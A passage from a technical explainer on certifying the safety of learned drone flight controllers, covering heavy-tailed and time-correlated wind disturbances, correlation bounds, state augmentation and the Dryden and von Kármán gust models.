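An engineer who doubts that the tail is light can rely on the variance alone, fit a tail to data, or argue that physics limits the disturbance. The next table gives the R that each choice requires in the linear system over 100 steps.

| Assumption about the noise | R for 0.01% failure | R for 0.0001% failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, σ equal to the standard deviation | 1.1 | 1.3 |
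| Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, known exactly | 2.4 | 11 |
| No push above 10 standard deviations | 11 | 13 |
| No push above 10 standard deviations, all in the worst direction | 20 | 20 |
| Variance only | 32 | 316 |

The variance-only row uses x² as a stochastic barrier function, and its expected value rises by at most 0.001 per step. The assumption is weak, but the margin grows tenfold each time the failure probability falls by a factor of 100. Even the variance can be hard to estimate, because the usual estimate itself has infinite variance when α is below 4.

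*Probabilistic Reachable Set Estimation for Saturated Systems with Unbounded Additive Disturbances* (Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini, 2025) derives a bound of this kind for linear systems whose actuators have limited strength. This limit matters under heavy tails because a very large disturbance can require more correction than the actuators can deliver. The method requires the system to settle by itself when the controller is off, which a drone's sideways position does not do.

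Relying on the variance alone is less of a disadvantage at modest failure probabilities. Ao and colleagues tested several controllers on a simulated mass and spring with truncated Student t noise, allowing a 5% chance of violating a position limit at any given time. The controller designed for Gaussian noise had a violation rate of 10% at its worst moment and an average cost of 3.10. The sub-Gaussian design stayed at 5% with an average cost of 3.84, and the variance-only design had no violations with an average cost of 6.34. These rates come from only 100 runs each. A design that protected against the worst recorded noise found no feasible plan in any of their three test problems.

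A fitted extreme-value tail gives much smaller margins than the variance alone, but the margins depend on the fitted α. When a tail that matches the Student t at five standard deviations is extrapolated to a failure probability of one in a million, R is 3.8 for α = 4, about 11 for α = 3, and 25 for α = 2.5. Data on a few hundred extreme gusts may not be enough to distinguish these values of α, so the engineer should use the heaviest tail consistent with the data.

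A physical limit on the noise makes the margin almost independent of the failure probability. Zero-mean noise that never exceeds b in size is sub-Gaussian with σ = b, which gives the third row of the table. The fourth row assumes that every push has the maximum size and the same direction, so it involves no probability. This worst case becomes very conservative over long flights. In the second 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues show that for L = 1 the worst-case margin grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the probabilistic bound at a single time grows with the square root of that number.

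The limit needs a justification, such as the maximum range of a sensor or a rule against flying above a certain wind speed. The largest disturbance in the log is not enough, because a later one could be larger. If the rule can fail, for example because a forecast is wrong, the failure bound should also include the probability of that.

A limit on jump size helps most when it is smaller than the distance to the unsafe set. *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies this case, in which an exit takes several jumps. Suppose a large gust has probability 0.0001 per step, and the drone needs ten steps to recover from one. If one gust is enough to push the drone out of its lane, the chance of failure in a one-minute flight is about 6%. If it takes two gusts within ten steps, the chance falls to about 0.006%, assuming the gusts are independent.

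## Disturbances correlated over time

Real gusts are not independent, because one that lasts two seconds pushes the drone the same way for twenty steps. For a system with one state variable, the effect can be calculated exactly:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t)

Here x is the drone's offset from the centre line, and the controller removes a tenth of the offset at every step. The pushes w(t) have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the pushes are independent, the standard deviation of x settles at 2.3σ. A limit at four standard deviations of x, or 9.2σ, looks safe because a Gaussian x is beyond it only 0.006% of the time.

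But a steady push of only σ would carry the drone to 10σ from the centre line, where the controller's correction balances the push. Starting from the centre line, the drone would cross the limit after 24 steps. A gust can push in one direction for that long, but independent pushes almost never do.

### How correlation widens the spread

To find the variance of x, write a for 0.9, square both sides of the equation and take averages:

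E[x(t+1)²] = a²E[x(t)²] + 2aE[x(t)w(t)] + σ²

If the pushes are independent, the middle term is zero, because x(t) depends only on earlier pushes. In the long run the two averages of x² are equal, so the variance is σ²/(1 − a²), or 5.3σ². *Linear Controller Design for Chance Constrained Systems* (Schildbach, Goulart and Morari, 2014) uses the matrix version of this formula for systems with several state variables. That version requires the pushes to be uncorrelated, but they don't have to be independent.

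If the pushes are correlated, the middle term remains. The state is a weighted sum of past pushes,

x(t) = w(t−1) + a·w(t−2) + a²·w(t−3) + …

so if ρ_k is the correlation between pushes k steps apart, E[x(t)w(t)] equals σ²(ρ₁ + aρ₂ + a²ρ₃ + …). Substituting this gives

Var(x) = σ²/(1 − a²) × [1 + 2(aρ₁ + a²ρ₂ + a³ρ₃ + …)]

Correlation multiplies the variance by the factor in brackets. If neighbouring pushes have correlation r, and the correlation shrinks by a factor of r with each further step, then ρ_k = r^k and the bracket simplifies to (1 + ar)/(1 − ar). For a = 0.9 and r = 0.9, this is 1.81/0.19, or about 9.5, so the standard deviation of x is about 3.1 times what it would be with uncorrelated pushes.

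The limit at 9.2σ is now only 1.3 standard deviations away, and a Gaussian x is beyond it about 20% of the time instead of 0.006%. In a one-minute flight of 600 steps, the drone spends an average of 117 steps beyond the limit, although no single push has become larger or more likely. At ten steps per second, r = 0.9 corresponds to a correlation time of about one second, so these gusts are shorter than the two-second gusts in the earlier examples.

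The system from the set-erosion experiment, x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) + w(t), is even more sensitive to correlation. Under independent Gaussian noise, an interval of ±1.12 was enough for a failure probability of 0.01% over 100 steps. With the same variance and r = 0.9, the probability that the state is outside that interval is about 19% at the last step alone.

### Why the verifier doesn't detect the problem

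A verifier computes the expected next value of V from the present state, which is valid only if the state is Markov. When pushes are correlated, x alone is not Markov. Suppose two drones are both at 5σ, but the last push was 2σ outwards on one and 2σ inwards on the other. With r = 0.9, their next pushes average 1.8σ outwards and 1.8σ inwards, so their next positions average 6.3σ and 2.7σ. The verifier ignores the last push, so it uses an average of 4.5σ for both drones.

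Let V(x) = x² and σ = 1. At x = 5, V is 25, and the verifier calculates an expected next value of 21.25, so the state passes. The true expected value is 39.9 for the first drone and 7.5 for the second.

The two errors do not cancel out over a flight, because a drone that is far from the centre line probably got there in a gust that is still blowing. If the pushes are Gaussian, the average next position of a drone at x, over all the histories that could have brought it there, is

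x × (a + r)/(1 + ar)

which is 0.9945x. The verifier assumes that the drone recovers 10% of its offset per step, but on average it recovers only about 0.5%.

### When correlation helps

Negative correlation can have the opposite effect. If r = −0.9, each push tends to undo the one before, and the bracket falls to 0.19/1.81, or 0.105. The standard deviation of x is then about a third of its value under independence, so the original limit is more than 12 standard deviations away and the certified probability is very conservative. Residuals that consist mostly of sensor error behave similarly, since the correlation between neighbouring residuals is near −0.5. An engineer who treats them as independent pushes would overestimate the spread of x about threefold.

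The proof still doesn't apply to negatively correlated pushes, because after an inward push the next tends to be outward, and V can then rise on average. The bracket depends on the product of a and r, so negative correlation can be harmful when a is also negative. A controller with a = −0.9 overcorrects, which makes the drone swing from side to side, and pushes that alternate in direction reinforce the swings. For that controller, r = −0.9 increases the standard deviation 3.1-fold and r = 0.9 reduces it. A system with several state variables may oscillate at its own frequency, and gusts that arrive at that frequency can reinforce the oscillation. An engineer therefore needs the correlations at all the lags that matter to the controller, not just the sign of the first.

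### Changing the time step

If an engineer shortens the time step to make the simulation more accurate but keeps the same noise law, this changes the physical wind being modeled. Suppose w is an acceleration with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², drawn independently at each step and held until the next. With a step of 0.1 seconds, each draw acts like a gust that lasts a tenth of a second. Shortening the step to 0.01 seconds makes every gust ten times shorter, so more of them cancel out.

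If w is instead a sudden change in speed, shortening the step without changing the size of w makes the wind stronger, because the drone undergoes ten times as many of these changes per second. The next table gives the standard deviation of the drone's change in speed over ten seconds without a controller. The last column is for an acceleration with the same standard deviation of 1 m/s² and a correlation time of two seconds.

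| Time step | Independent accelerations of 1 m/s² | Independent kicks of 0.1 m/s | Correlated accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 5.7 m/s |
| 0.01 s | 0.32 m/s | 3.2 m/s | 5.7 m/s |
| 0.001 s | 0.10 m/s | 10 m/s | 5.7 m/s |

To keep the wind's effect the same with independent noise, the engineer must scale the kicks with the square root of the time step, so the accelerations scale with the inverse of that square root. As the time step approaches zero, this gives white noise, whose values at any two different times are uncorrelated. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Tracking Differentiator with Multiple Stochastic Disturbances*, call white noise an idealisation and point out that real processes often have finite or even long correlation times.

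A gust model with an explicit correlation time avoids the problem. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) defines its gusts in continuous time and then derives the discrete version:

w(t+1) = g·w(t) + √(1 − g²) × σ × ξ(t), where g = exp(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the time step, τ is the correlation time, and the ξ(t) are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. Shortening the step moves g closer to 1 but doesn't change the variance or the correlation time.

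With a continuous-time certificate, such as the one in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024), the engineer doesn't have to choose a time step. But if the noise is Brownian motion, its increments are still independent, so the engineer must model the gusts separately.

### Adding the wind to the state

The gust equation above also gives the most direct fix. The pair (x(t), w(t)) is Markov, because it determines x(t+1) exactly and w(t+1) up to the independent number ξ(t). The engineer can therefore add the wind to the state, write the certificate as V(x, w), and have the verifier average over ξ. The proof with Ville's inequality then applies unchanged.

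For the system with a = 0.9 and r = 0.9, one such function is

V(x, w) = x² + 9.47xw + 50.1w²

The expected change in V in one step is −0.19x² + 9.53σ², whatever the present wind. V therefore falls on average whenever x is more than 7.1σ from the centre line. This threshold equals the true standard deviation of x. Under the false assumption of independence, x² seemed to fall on average whenever x was more than 2.3σ from the centre line. In the augmented state, V can fall even while the wind is pushing the drone outwards, because the w terms already include the displacement that the present gust will cause, and they shrink as the gust dies down.

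The main drawback is the extra dimension. If a verifier uses 200 grid points per variable, adding one wind variable to the drone's two state variables increases the grid from 40,000 points to 8 million. Wind in three directions adds at least three variables, and more realistic turbulence filters add several per direction. Badings and colleagues already had difficulty with four state variables.

The certificate also has to cover a wide range of wind. Even if the engineer cuts off ξ at four standard deviations, a long run of extreme values can still push w to 17σ. The verifier must either cover that whole range or count wind outside a smaller range as a failure. The initial set must also include a range for the wind. If that range is two standard deviations either side of the mean, about 5% of flights start outside it, unless the operator measures the wind before take-off.

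The policy doesn't have to observe the wind for this repair to work, because V(x, w) is used only in the proof. A network that takes only position and speed as input can be certified in the augmented state if V falls on average for every wind in the range. But such a policy can respond to a gust only after the drone has drifted, so a certificate that guarantees a high probability of safety may not exist.

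Observing the wind can help a lot. If a policy in the example knew the last push exactly and could cancel the predictable 90% of the next one, the standard deviation of x would fall from 7.1σ to σ. This is less than the 2.3σ under independent pushes, because independent pushes cannot be predicted.

Real policies have to rely on wind estimates. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) lists onboard wind estimates, training in varied winds, and changing the reward as ways to make a learned controller aware of the wind. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) tested a policy with a learned wind estimate in simulated turbulence. The wind inputs accounted for up to half of the policy's total improvement, with the largest share in strong wind, but made almost no difference to vertical control.

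An estimator that uses past measurements has a memory that affects the controls, so the augmented state must include that memory as well as the true wind. A controller with integral action adds up past errors to cancel a steady wind, so the state must include that sum too. For a recurrent network with dozens of internal variables, a grid over the augmented state would be infeasible.

### Bounding the correlation

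An engineer who doesn't have a reliable gust model may still be able to limit how strongly the pushes are correlated. Fiacchini and Alamo (2020), in *Probabilistic reachable and invariant sets for linear systems with correlated disturbance*, developed a method for this that applies to linear systems

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + w(t)

where A is a matrix that already includes the controller. To separate the effect of the noise from that of the starting state, they define z(t) by the same equation with z(0) = 0. A matrix Γ is a correlation bound if, at every step,

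E[z(t+1)z(t+1)ᵀ] ≤ A·E[z(t)z(t)ᵀ]·Aᵀ + Γ

where ᵀ denotes the transpose and ≤ means that the right side minus the left side has no negative eigenvalues. With one state variable, this says that the mean square of z grows no faster than it would under uncorrelated noise of variance Γ. The engineer can then replace the correlated noise with uncorrelated noise of that larger variance, and the calculated covariance of the state will be an upper bound on the true one.

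Computing Γ doesn't require the exact correlations. With one state variable, it is enough to know an upper bound σ² on the mean square of each push and constants α, β and γ, with γ between 0 and 1, such that

ρ_k² ≤ α + βγ^k

for every lag k. The β term covers correlation that dies away and the α term covers correlation that never does. The noise does not have to be stationary, so both its variance and its correlations may change over time within these bounds. It doesn't need a mean of zero either, because the method works with mean squares and products rather than variances, and a steady wind simply counts as permanent correlation. The system itself must be stable, so that the effects of old pushes fade.

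For pushes with ρ_k = 0.9^k, the constants are α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 0.81, and Fiacchini and Alamo's formula gives Γ = 9.5σ², which matches the exact calculation above. The constants α = 1 and β = 0 are valid for any correlation, so an engineer who knows nothing about the correlation can use them. They give Γ = 19σ², which is also exact for a push that never changes. So in this system, correlation can increase the standard deviation by at most a factor of 4.4.

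A bound on the covariance leads to a bound on probability through Chebyshev's inequality. If Γ_t is the bound on the covariance of z(t), and the system has n state variables, then

P(z(t)ᵀ·Γ_t⁻¹·z(t) > q) ≤ n/q

for any positive q. If the noise is jointly Gaussian, the engineer can use the much smaller Gaussian tail instead. The next table gives the limit that x exceeds at most 1% of the time, measured in standard deviations of x under independent pushes.

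| What the engineer knows about the correlation | Limit for Gaussian noise | Limit by Chebyshev's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes are independent | 2.6 | 10 |
| ρ_k is at most 0.9^k | 8.0 | 31 |
| Nothing | 11 | 44 |

These limits apply to any single time. For a whole flight, the engineer has to add up the failure probabilities of all the steps.

Fiacchini and Alamo tested the method on a system with two state variables, first with filtered Gaussian noise and then with a constant random push. They simulated 1,000 starting states for 100 steps each, and the frequency of violations always stayed below the bound. But they tested only allowed violation rates of 10% to 50%, so the results provide little evidence about rates as low as one in a million.

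Several control methods for linear systems accept correlated noise. Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) describe a predictive controller that satisfies probabilistic constraints under correlated and unbounded disturbances, and need i.i.d. noise only for a result on average performance. Hewing and Zeilinger (*Scenario-based Probabilistic Reachable Sets for Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control*) compute the likely range of states from sampled disturbance sequences. A sequence that covers a whole flight preserves the correlation, but each flight counts as only one sample. Chaouach, Fiacchini and Alamo (*Stochastic model predictive control for linear systems affected by correlated disturbances*, 2022) base a predictive controller on a bound on the correlation, and call the usual assumption of independence generally unrealistic.

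All of these methods rely on linearity, which ensures that a past push has the same effect wherever the drone was at the time. A neural network policy makes the loop nonlinear even if the drone's own dynamics are linear. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene, 2025) still presents the correlation bound as a replacement for i.i.d. noise in stable linear loops. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published extension to nonlinear systems or neural policies, although one may exist under another name.

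Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, constructs safety certificates for nonlinear systems with unknown dynamics from what he calls non-i.i.d. trajectories. The term refers to the recorded states, which depend on each other in any dynamical system, even when the noise is independent, so it doesn't imply that the certificate covers correlated gusts.

### Bounding the average push

For a nonlinear loop, the engineer can split each push into a predictable part and a surprise:

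w(t) = m(t) + n(t)

Here m(t) is the average of w(t) given the history so far, so n(t) has mean zero for any history. If the size of m(t) never exceeds M, the verifier can check the expected-decrease condition for every m of size up to M and average only over n. The certificate then covers any pattern of correlation within that limit, provided n also has the assumed distribution given the history.

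Set erosion can handle the same split. Liu and colleagues analyse a nonlinear system with sub-Gaussian noise and a second disturbance that they assume only to be bounded. The second disturbance can represent m. The engineer uses a deterministic verifier to check every possible sequence of m, including a constant one, and then adds the usual probabilistic margin for n. Since the method needs only a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, it can be applied to neural policies.

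The drawback is that the worst case includes a gust that never ends. In the example with r = 0.9, suppose no push exceeds 4σ. The predictable part is then at most 3.6σ, and if it always acts in the same direction, it can hold the drone 36σ from the centre line. The surprises add a standard deviation of σ to the drone's position, so a margin of four standard deviations brings the limit to 40σ. With the same margin, the exact calculation for correlated Gaussian pushes gives 28σ, and the calculation for independent pushes gave 9.2σ. V = x² also fails the decrease condition everywhere within 36σ of the centre line, so this certificate cannot prove that the drone reaches a narrower target.

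Some results for nonlinear systems assume neither independent disturbances nor the worst case. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) defines its system in terms of the full history, without assuming independence in that definition. The user still has to show that the certificate's condition holds given that history, which is difficult when gusts persist.

Koh, Bang and Han (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds*, assume that each disturbance, given the history, has a mean of zero and a covariance below a known bound. The disturbances need not be independent or follow a known distribution. These assumptions allow periods when disturbances are stronger but still average zero, and they exclude a persistent gust. They also treat the linearisation error as independent of the random state and leave the more realistic case, in which it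 depends on the state, to future work.

### Long memory

A single gust filter produces correlations that decay exponentially. In a process with long memory, they decay much more slowly, for example as ρ_k = 1/√(1 + k), where k is the number of steps between two disturbances. At 100 steps this correlation is still about 0.1, while an exponential decay of 0.9^k has fallen to about 0.00003. No finite set of linear filters reproduces the slower decay exactly, because the correlations from each filter eventually decay exponentially.

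The effect of long memory on the state depends on how fast the controller recovers, because the variance formula multiplies ρ_k by a^k. With a = 0.9, this slowly decaying correlation increases the standard deviation 2.8-fold, slightly less than the 3.1-fold increase for ρ_k = 0.9^k. The controller corrects most of a disturbance's effect before the long tail of the correlation matters. With a = 0.99, recovery is slower and the long memory has the larger effect, a 5.6-fold increase compared with 4.2-fold for the exponential decay.

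A sum of several filters, about one for each factor of ten in time scale, can approximate long memory over a limited range. Covering a tenth of a second to an hour takes about five filters, which raises the drone's state variables from two to seven, too many for the grid-based verifiers described so far. For a linear loop, the correlation bound with α = 1 needs no filters, but it is loose. At a = 0.99 it allows for a 14-fold increase, while the actual increase is 5.6-fold.

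Long memory also makes the average wind slower to estimate. Halving the standard error takes four times as much data with independent readings, but about 16 times as much with ρ_k = 1/√(1 + k). If the correlation lasts longer than a flight, the engineer again has to compare logs from different flights.

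## Wind turbulence models for learned flight controllers

Aircraft engineers have used models of correlated gusts since the 1950s. The two most common, the Dryden and von Kármán models, are both in American military specifications. Moorhouse and Heffley, in *The Status of Military Specifications with Regard to Atmospheric Turbulence*, describe the choice as a trade between correctness and convenience, because the von Kármán model has the more accurate spectrum and the Dryden model is easier to compute. The Dryden model also suits safety certificates, because a filter with a few state variables reproduces it exactly and an engineer can add those variables to the drone's state.

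### The two spectra

Both models split a gust into three components: longitudinal (along the flight path), lateral (sideways) and vertical. For each component they give a power spectral density S(ω), which shows how much of the gust's variance comes from each frequency ω. For the longitudinal gust, the densities are

Dryden: S(ω) = σ² × 2L/(πU) × 1/(1 + (Lω/U)²)

von Kármán: S(ω) = σ² × 2L/(πU) × 1/(1 + (1.339Lω/U)²)^(5/6)

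Here σ is the turbulence intensity, the standard deviation of the gust speed. The length scale L is roughly the distance over which gusts stay correlated, and U is the aircraft's airspeed. Both models describe turbulence as a pattern in space, so an aircraft that flies twice as fast meets the same gusts in half the time.

The lateral and vertical gusts have a slightly more complicated spectrum. In the Dryden model it is

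S(ω) = σ² × L/(πU) × (1 + 3(Lω/U)²)/(1 + (Lω/U)²)²

and the von Kármán version again has a fractional power, 11/6, in the denominator.

At high frequencies the Dryden spectrum falls as 1/ω² and the von Kármán spectrum as 1/ω^(5/3), so the Dryden model has weaker fast gusts. Moorhouse and Heffley consider this unimportant unless the frequencies that matter to the aircraft are at least about ten times the break frequency U/L, where the spectrum begins to fall. For a drone with an airspeed U of 10 m/s and a length scale L of 200 metres, the break frequency is 0.05 radians per second, or one cycle in about two minutes. A drone that responds within a second is affected by gusts at more than 100 times that frequency. At 1 Hz, the Dryden spectrum has a third of the power of the von Kármán spectrum. Gusts above 1 Hz, which a controller has the least time to correct, make up 0.5% of the total variance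 in the Dryden model and 2.3% in the von Kármán model.

### Length scale, intensity and altitude

Neither model fixes σ or L. The military specifications supply them as functions of altitude. Madden, in *Verifying Implementation of the Dryden Turbulence Model and MIL-F-8785 Gust Gradient*, gives the formulas from MIL-F-8785B, a specification published in 1969. At a height of h metres, up to 533 metres (1,750 feet), they are

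horizontal L = 533^(2/3) × h^(1/3)

vertical L = h

vertical σ = horizontal σ × (h/533)^(1/3)

Above 533 metres, the length scale L stays constant and the turbulence is equally strong in all directions. The correlation times in the next table are L/U, with an airspeed U of 10 m/s.

| Height | Horizontal L | Vertical L | Vertical σ / horizontal σ | Correlation time, horizontal | Correlation time, vertical |
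|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 142 m | 10 m | 0.27 | 14 s | 1 s |
| 28 m | 200 m | 28 m | 0.37 | 20 s | 2.8 s |
| 100 m | 305 m | 100 m | 0.57 | 31 s | 10 s |
| 533 m and above | 533 m | 533 m | 1 | 53 s | 53 s |

A drone that descends from 100 to 10 metres therefore meets vertical gusts that change ten times as fast, so no single noise law describes the whole descent, even if the weather stays the same.

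A later specification, MIL-F-8785C, recommends a vertical intensity near the ground of 10% of the mean wind speed, so a wind of 8 m/s gives a σ of 0.8 m/s. Above 610 metres (2,000 feet), MathWorks' *Dryden Wind Turbulence Model (Continuous)* looks up the intensity by altitude and by the probability that real turbulence is stronger. That probability is 1% for the "light" setting, 0.1% for "moderate" and 0.001% for "severe". An engineer who certifies a controller for moderate turbulence therefore leaves out the worst 0.1% of conditions, which is 1,000 times the failure probability that a 99.9999% certificate allows. Unless the aircraft stays on the ground in those conditions, the engineer should add that 0.1% to the failure bound.

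### Turning white noise into gusts

A computer produces Dryden gusts by passing white noise through a filter. For the longitudinal gust w, the filter has one state variable, the gust itself, and follows

w(t+1) = g·w(t) + √(1 − g²) × σ × ξ(t), where g = exp(−UΔt/L)

This is the gust equation from the previous section with the correlation time set to L/U. Each ξ(t) is again an independent Gaussian random variable with variance 1.

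With an airspeed of 10 m/s, a length scale of 200 metres and a controller that runs at 50 Hz, the time step is 0.02 seconds and

g = exp(−10 × 0.02/200) = exp(−0.001) ≈ 0.999

Successive gusts are almost identical because the random number added at each step has a standard deviation of only 4.5% of σ. For estimating the average gust, 2,000 logged readings, or 40 seconds of flight, provide only as much information as one independent reading. An hour of flight therefore provides the equivalent of 90 independent readings.

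If a simple controller removes 2% of the drone's offset at each step, Dryden gusts make the standard deviation of the offset 9.7 times what it would be with independent pushes, by the variance formula from the previous section. A steady wind would increase it by almost the same factor, 9.95.

The von Kármán spectrum has no exact filter of this kind. The spectrum of a linear filter with finitely many state variables is a ratio of two polynomials in ω², so at high frequencies it falls as an even power of ω, such as 1/ω² or 1/ω⁴, and cannot match the von Kármán spectrum's 1/ω^(5/3). Engineers therefore use filters that approximate the von Kármán spectrum over a limited range. The filters in MathWorks' *Von Karman Wind Turbulence Model (Continuous)* are valid for Lω/U below 50. This range covers most gusts that matter for an airliner, but for the drone in the example it ends at 0.4 Hz. At that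 frequency the longitudinal filter has about 30% less power than the von Kármán spectrum, and the gap widens at higher frequencies.

### The augmented state for a flight controller

A certificate for Dryden gusts needs the state variables of every gust filter as well as those of the aircraft. The lateral filter has two, z₁ and z₂. When the time step is much shorter than L/U, they follow

z₁(t+1) = g·z₁(t) + √(1 − g²) × ξ(t)

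z₂(t+1) = g·z₂(t) + (1 − g)·z₁(t)

lateral gust = σ × (1.22z₁ − 0.52z₂)

The current gust alone is not enough to predict the next one, because different pairs of z₁ and z₂ can give the same gust now and different gusts later. Lateral gusts more than 2L/U apart in time (40 seconds in the example) are also negatively correlated.

For the drone in the four-metre lane, modelling the lateral gust raises the number of state variables from two to four, which is about the limit for the verifier of Badings and colleagues. A full quadrotor model has twelve state variables without wind. The next table adds the state variables for the wind filters in the MathWorks documentation.

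| State variables | Dryden | Von Kármán, approximated |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 12 |
| Longitudinal gust | 1 | 2 |
| Lateral gust | 2 | 3 |
| Vertical gust | 2 | 3 |
| Rotational gusts (roll, pitch, yaw) | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 23 |

Rotational gusts account for wind that differs from one side of the aircraft to the other. Even a grid with ten points per variable would need 10²⁰ points to cover 20 variables.

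Because the gusts change so slowly, the engineer can get a good bound for the controller in the example without the filters. The engineer assumes that each push stays within four standard deviations but can take any value in that range at any time. The worst case is then a constant push at the limit, which holds the drone away from the centre line by 200 times the standard deviation of a single push. In the same units, the exact calculation for correlated Gaussian pushes gives 195 for four standard deviations of the offset, so the worst-case assumption widens the limit by less than 3%. The engineer still has to add the probability that a gust goes outside the range during the flight.

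A certificate in the augmented state also depends on g, which the engineer will not know exactly. If the model uses a length scale of 200 metres but the true value is 100, the new random part of each gust is about 41% larger than modelled, and the total variation distance between the real and modelled laws for the next gust is at least 0.17. The N × e bound then gives no guarantee after seven steps, or 0.14 seconds. The error is much milder in Wasserstein distance, about 1.5 cm/s per step for a σ of 1 m/s. It is safer for the verifier to check the expected-decrease condition over a range of g. Airspeeds of 5 to 15 m/s and length scales of 100 to 300 metres give values of g between 0.9970 and 0.9997, and the proof still holds if g varies within that range during the flight.

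### What the models assume

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Gusts are Gaussian | Violent gusts occur more often than a Gaussian allows |
| Gusts are stationary | The weather changes |
| Statistics are the same everywhere at a given height | The drone passes a building or a row of trees |
| The pattern of gusts is frozen while the aircraft flies through it | The drone hovers or flies slowly |
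| The average gust is zero | A steady wind blows |

MathWorks describes its model as an average over all clear-air conditions that leaves out terrain roughness, the change of temperature with height, wind shear and the strength of the mean wind. These omissions matter most near the ground, where small drones fly and where terrain and temperature strongly affect gusts. The mean wind is the easiest of these factors to add, because the verifier can treat it as an unknown constant within a range.

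The models can convert distance into time because they treat turbulence as a frozen pattern. An airliner at 250 m/s crosses a 500-metre eddy in two seconds, and the eddy hardly changes in that time. If the engineer enters a hovering drone's ground speed of zero in the gust equation, then g = 1, the random term vanishes, and the modelled gust never changes. In reality, the wind carries new eddies past the drone, and each eddy changes shape as it passes.

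Using airspeed instead of ground speed fixes part of this problem. A drone hovering in a steady 8 m/s wind has an airspeed of 8 m/s, so the model gives a correlation time of 25 seconds for a 200-metre length scale. But in a light wind of 3 m/s with gusts of 2 m/s, the speed at which eddies pass varies greatly, and a 200-metre eddy would take over a minute to pass, long enough for it to change. The documentation for MathWorks' *uavWindTurbulence* restricts the frozen pattern to aircraft whose ground speed is large compared with the turbulence, and refers users with slow or hovering drones to a separate model.

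### The review of NASA's turbulence software

Even experienced users can lose track of what a gust model assumes. In 2013, NASA's Langley Research Center began reviewing how its flight simulators model turbulence, after test pilots' comments suggested that a simulated airliner might not respond to turbulence realistically. Madden writes that the part of the review covering the Dryden software "led to rediscovery of model assumptions".

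One of these assumptions concerned a term in the gust filter that depends on airspeed and length scale. The old code applied this term as a constant factor after the filter, which is correct only if airspeed and length scale stay constant throughout the flight. If airspeed suddenly doubled, the code would immediately make the current gust 41% stronger, although flying faster should only make the aircraft meet new gusts sooner. The reviewers found the error by reading the code. Their tests could not have caught it, because each one held both quantities constant.

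The other assumption was that the white noise was smooth. The old code joined successive random numbers with straight lines before passing them to the filter, because NASA had built its filter library mainly for control systems, where inputs are smooth. White noise is not smooth, and the straight lines removed up to 7% of the variance of the gusts and up to 19% of the variance of the rotational gusts. Holding each number constant until the next one largely removed the loss, provided the code did this only in the first filter of each chain. Doing it in every filter made the variance up to 3% too large.

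A 7% loss matters for rare events. Suppose an engineer samples gusts from the old code and sets a limit at five standard deviations of those samples. That limit is only 4.8 standard deviations of the intended gusts, so a Gaussian gust exceeds it about two and a half times as often as the engineer calculates.

Earlier checks of the software had used tens to hundreds of thousands of simulated values, which seemed arbitrary to Madden. He calculated how many values are needed to reproduce the spectrum with high confidence. For an aircraft flying at 300 feet per second, with a length scale of 1,750 feet and a sampling rate of 20 Hz, he got 17 million values, or about ten days of simulated flight.

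Madden also warns against running the model at too many steps per second. The shortest gust the software can represent is 2U/f metres long, where U is the aircraft's speed in metres per second and f is the number of steps per second. If this is shorter than the aircraft, the usual approximation that the gust speed is the same across the whole aircraft is no longer valid. For a drone flying at 10 m/s with a 50 Hz model, the shortest gust is 0.4 metres long, about the width of a small quadrotor. Increasing the control rate without changing the gust model can therefore make the simulation less realistic.

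### What measurements of gusts show

Researchers often study gusts through increments, the changes in wind speed over a fixed time interval. In the Dryden model, increments are Gaussian over every interval. *Small and Large Scale Fluctuations in Atmospheric Wind Speeds* compares increments in the atmosphere with those in laboratory turbulence. In the laboratory, increments are Gaussian over long intervals but intermittent over short ones, meaning they have heavy tails, with quiet periods and sudden jumps. In the atmosphere, increments remain intermittent over a broad range of intervals.

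That paper's explanation is that atmospheric wind is a mixture of many periods, each with ordinary turbulence of a different strength. *Statistical analysis of wind speed fluctuation and increments of non-stationary atmospheric boundary layer turbulence* (2008) tests a similar idea, due to Castaing and colleagues, on wind data from Lammefjord in Denmark. The model assumes that increments within a short window are Gaussian, with a standard deviation that varies from one window to the next. The resulting distributions fit the measured increments well. Some recordings had fat tails even for increments over long times, and the paper cites a suggestion by Boettcher and colleagues that fluctuations in the mean wind cause them.

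To see the effect on rare gusts, suppose the standard deviation of the increments is lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in its logarithm. The local standard deviation is then within a factor of 1.65 of its median about two thirds of the time. An increment of more than five overall standard deviations in a given direction has a probability of about 0.0009, 3,000 times the Gaussian figure. All moments of the increments are finite, so their distribution is compatible with polynomial certificates, but it is not sub-Gaussian for any σ.

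Moorhouse and Heffley report that pilots notice the symmetry of Gaussian turbulence in simulators. Each disturbance is soon followed by one that corrects it, so pilots can let the aircraft fly "hands off". They list several models with more realistic gusts. One from the University of Virginia keeps the Dryden filter but varies its intensity and length scale at random. A certificate for this model needs at least one more state variable, the current intensity, but ξ(t) can remain Gaussian. The model's drawback in a simulator is that results vary more from run to run.

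Wind in cities is harder to model because buildings create turbulence. According to Caltech, extreme turbulence arises where fast wind meets still air around a tall building. Researchers from Caltech and Nvidia tested a learning controller called FALCON in such conditions by mounting a wing in a wind tunnel behind a large cylinder, which produced strong, irregular fluctuations. FALCON learned to stabilise the wing after about nine minutes. The experiment shows that a controller can adapt to turbulence very different from that in the standard models, but it does not give a probability of failure.

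### Discrete gusts

Aircraft certification also uses gusts of a fixed shape. The usual one is the "one minus cosine" gust, which rises smoothly to a peak and falls again:

w(s) = (A/2) × (1 − cos(πs/H)), for s from 0 to 2H

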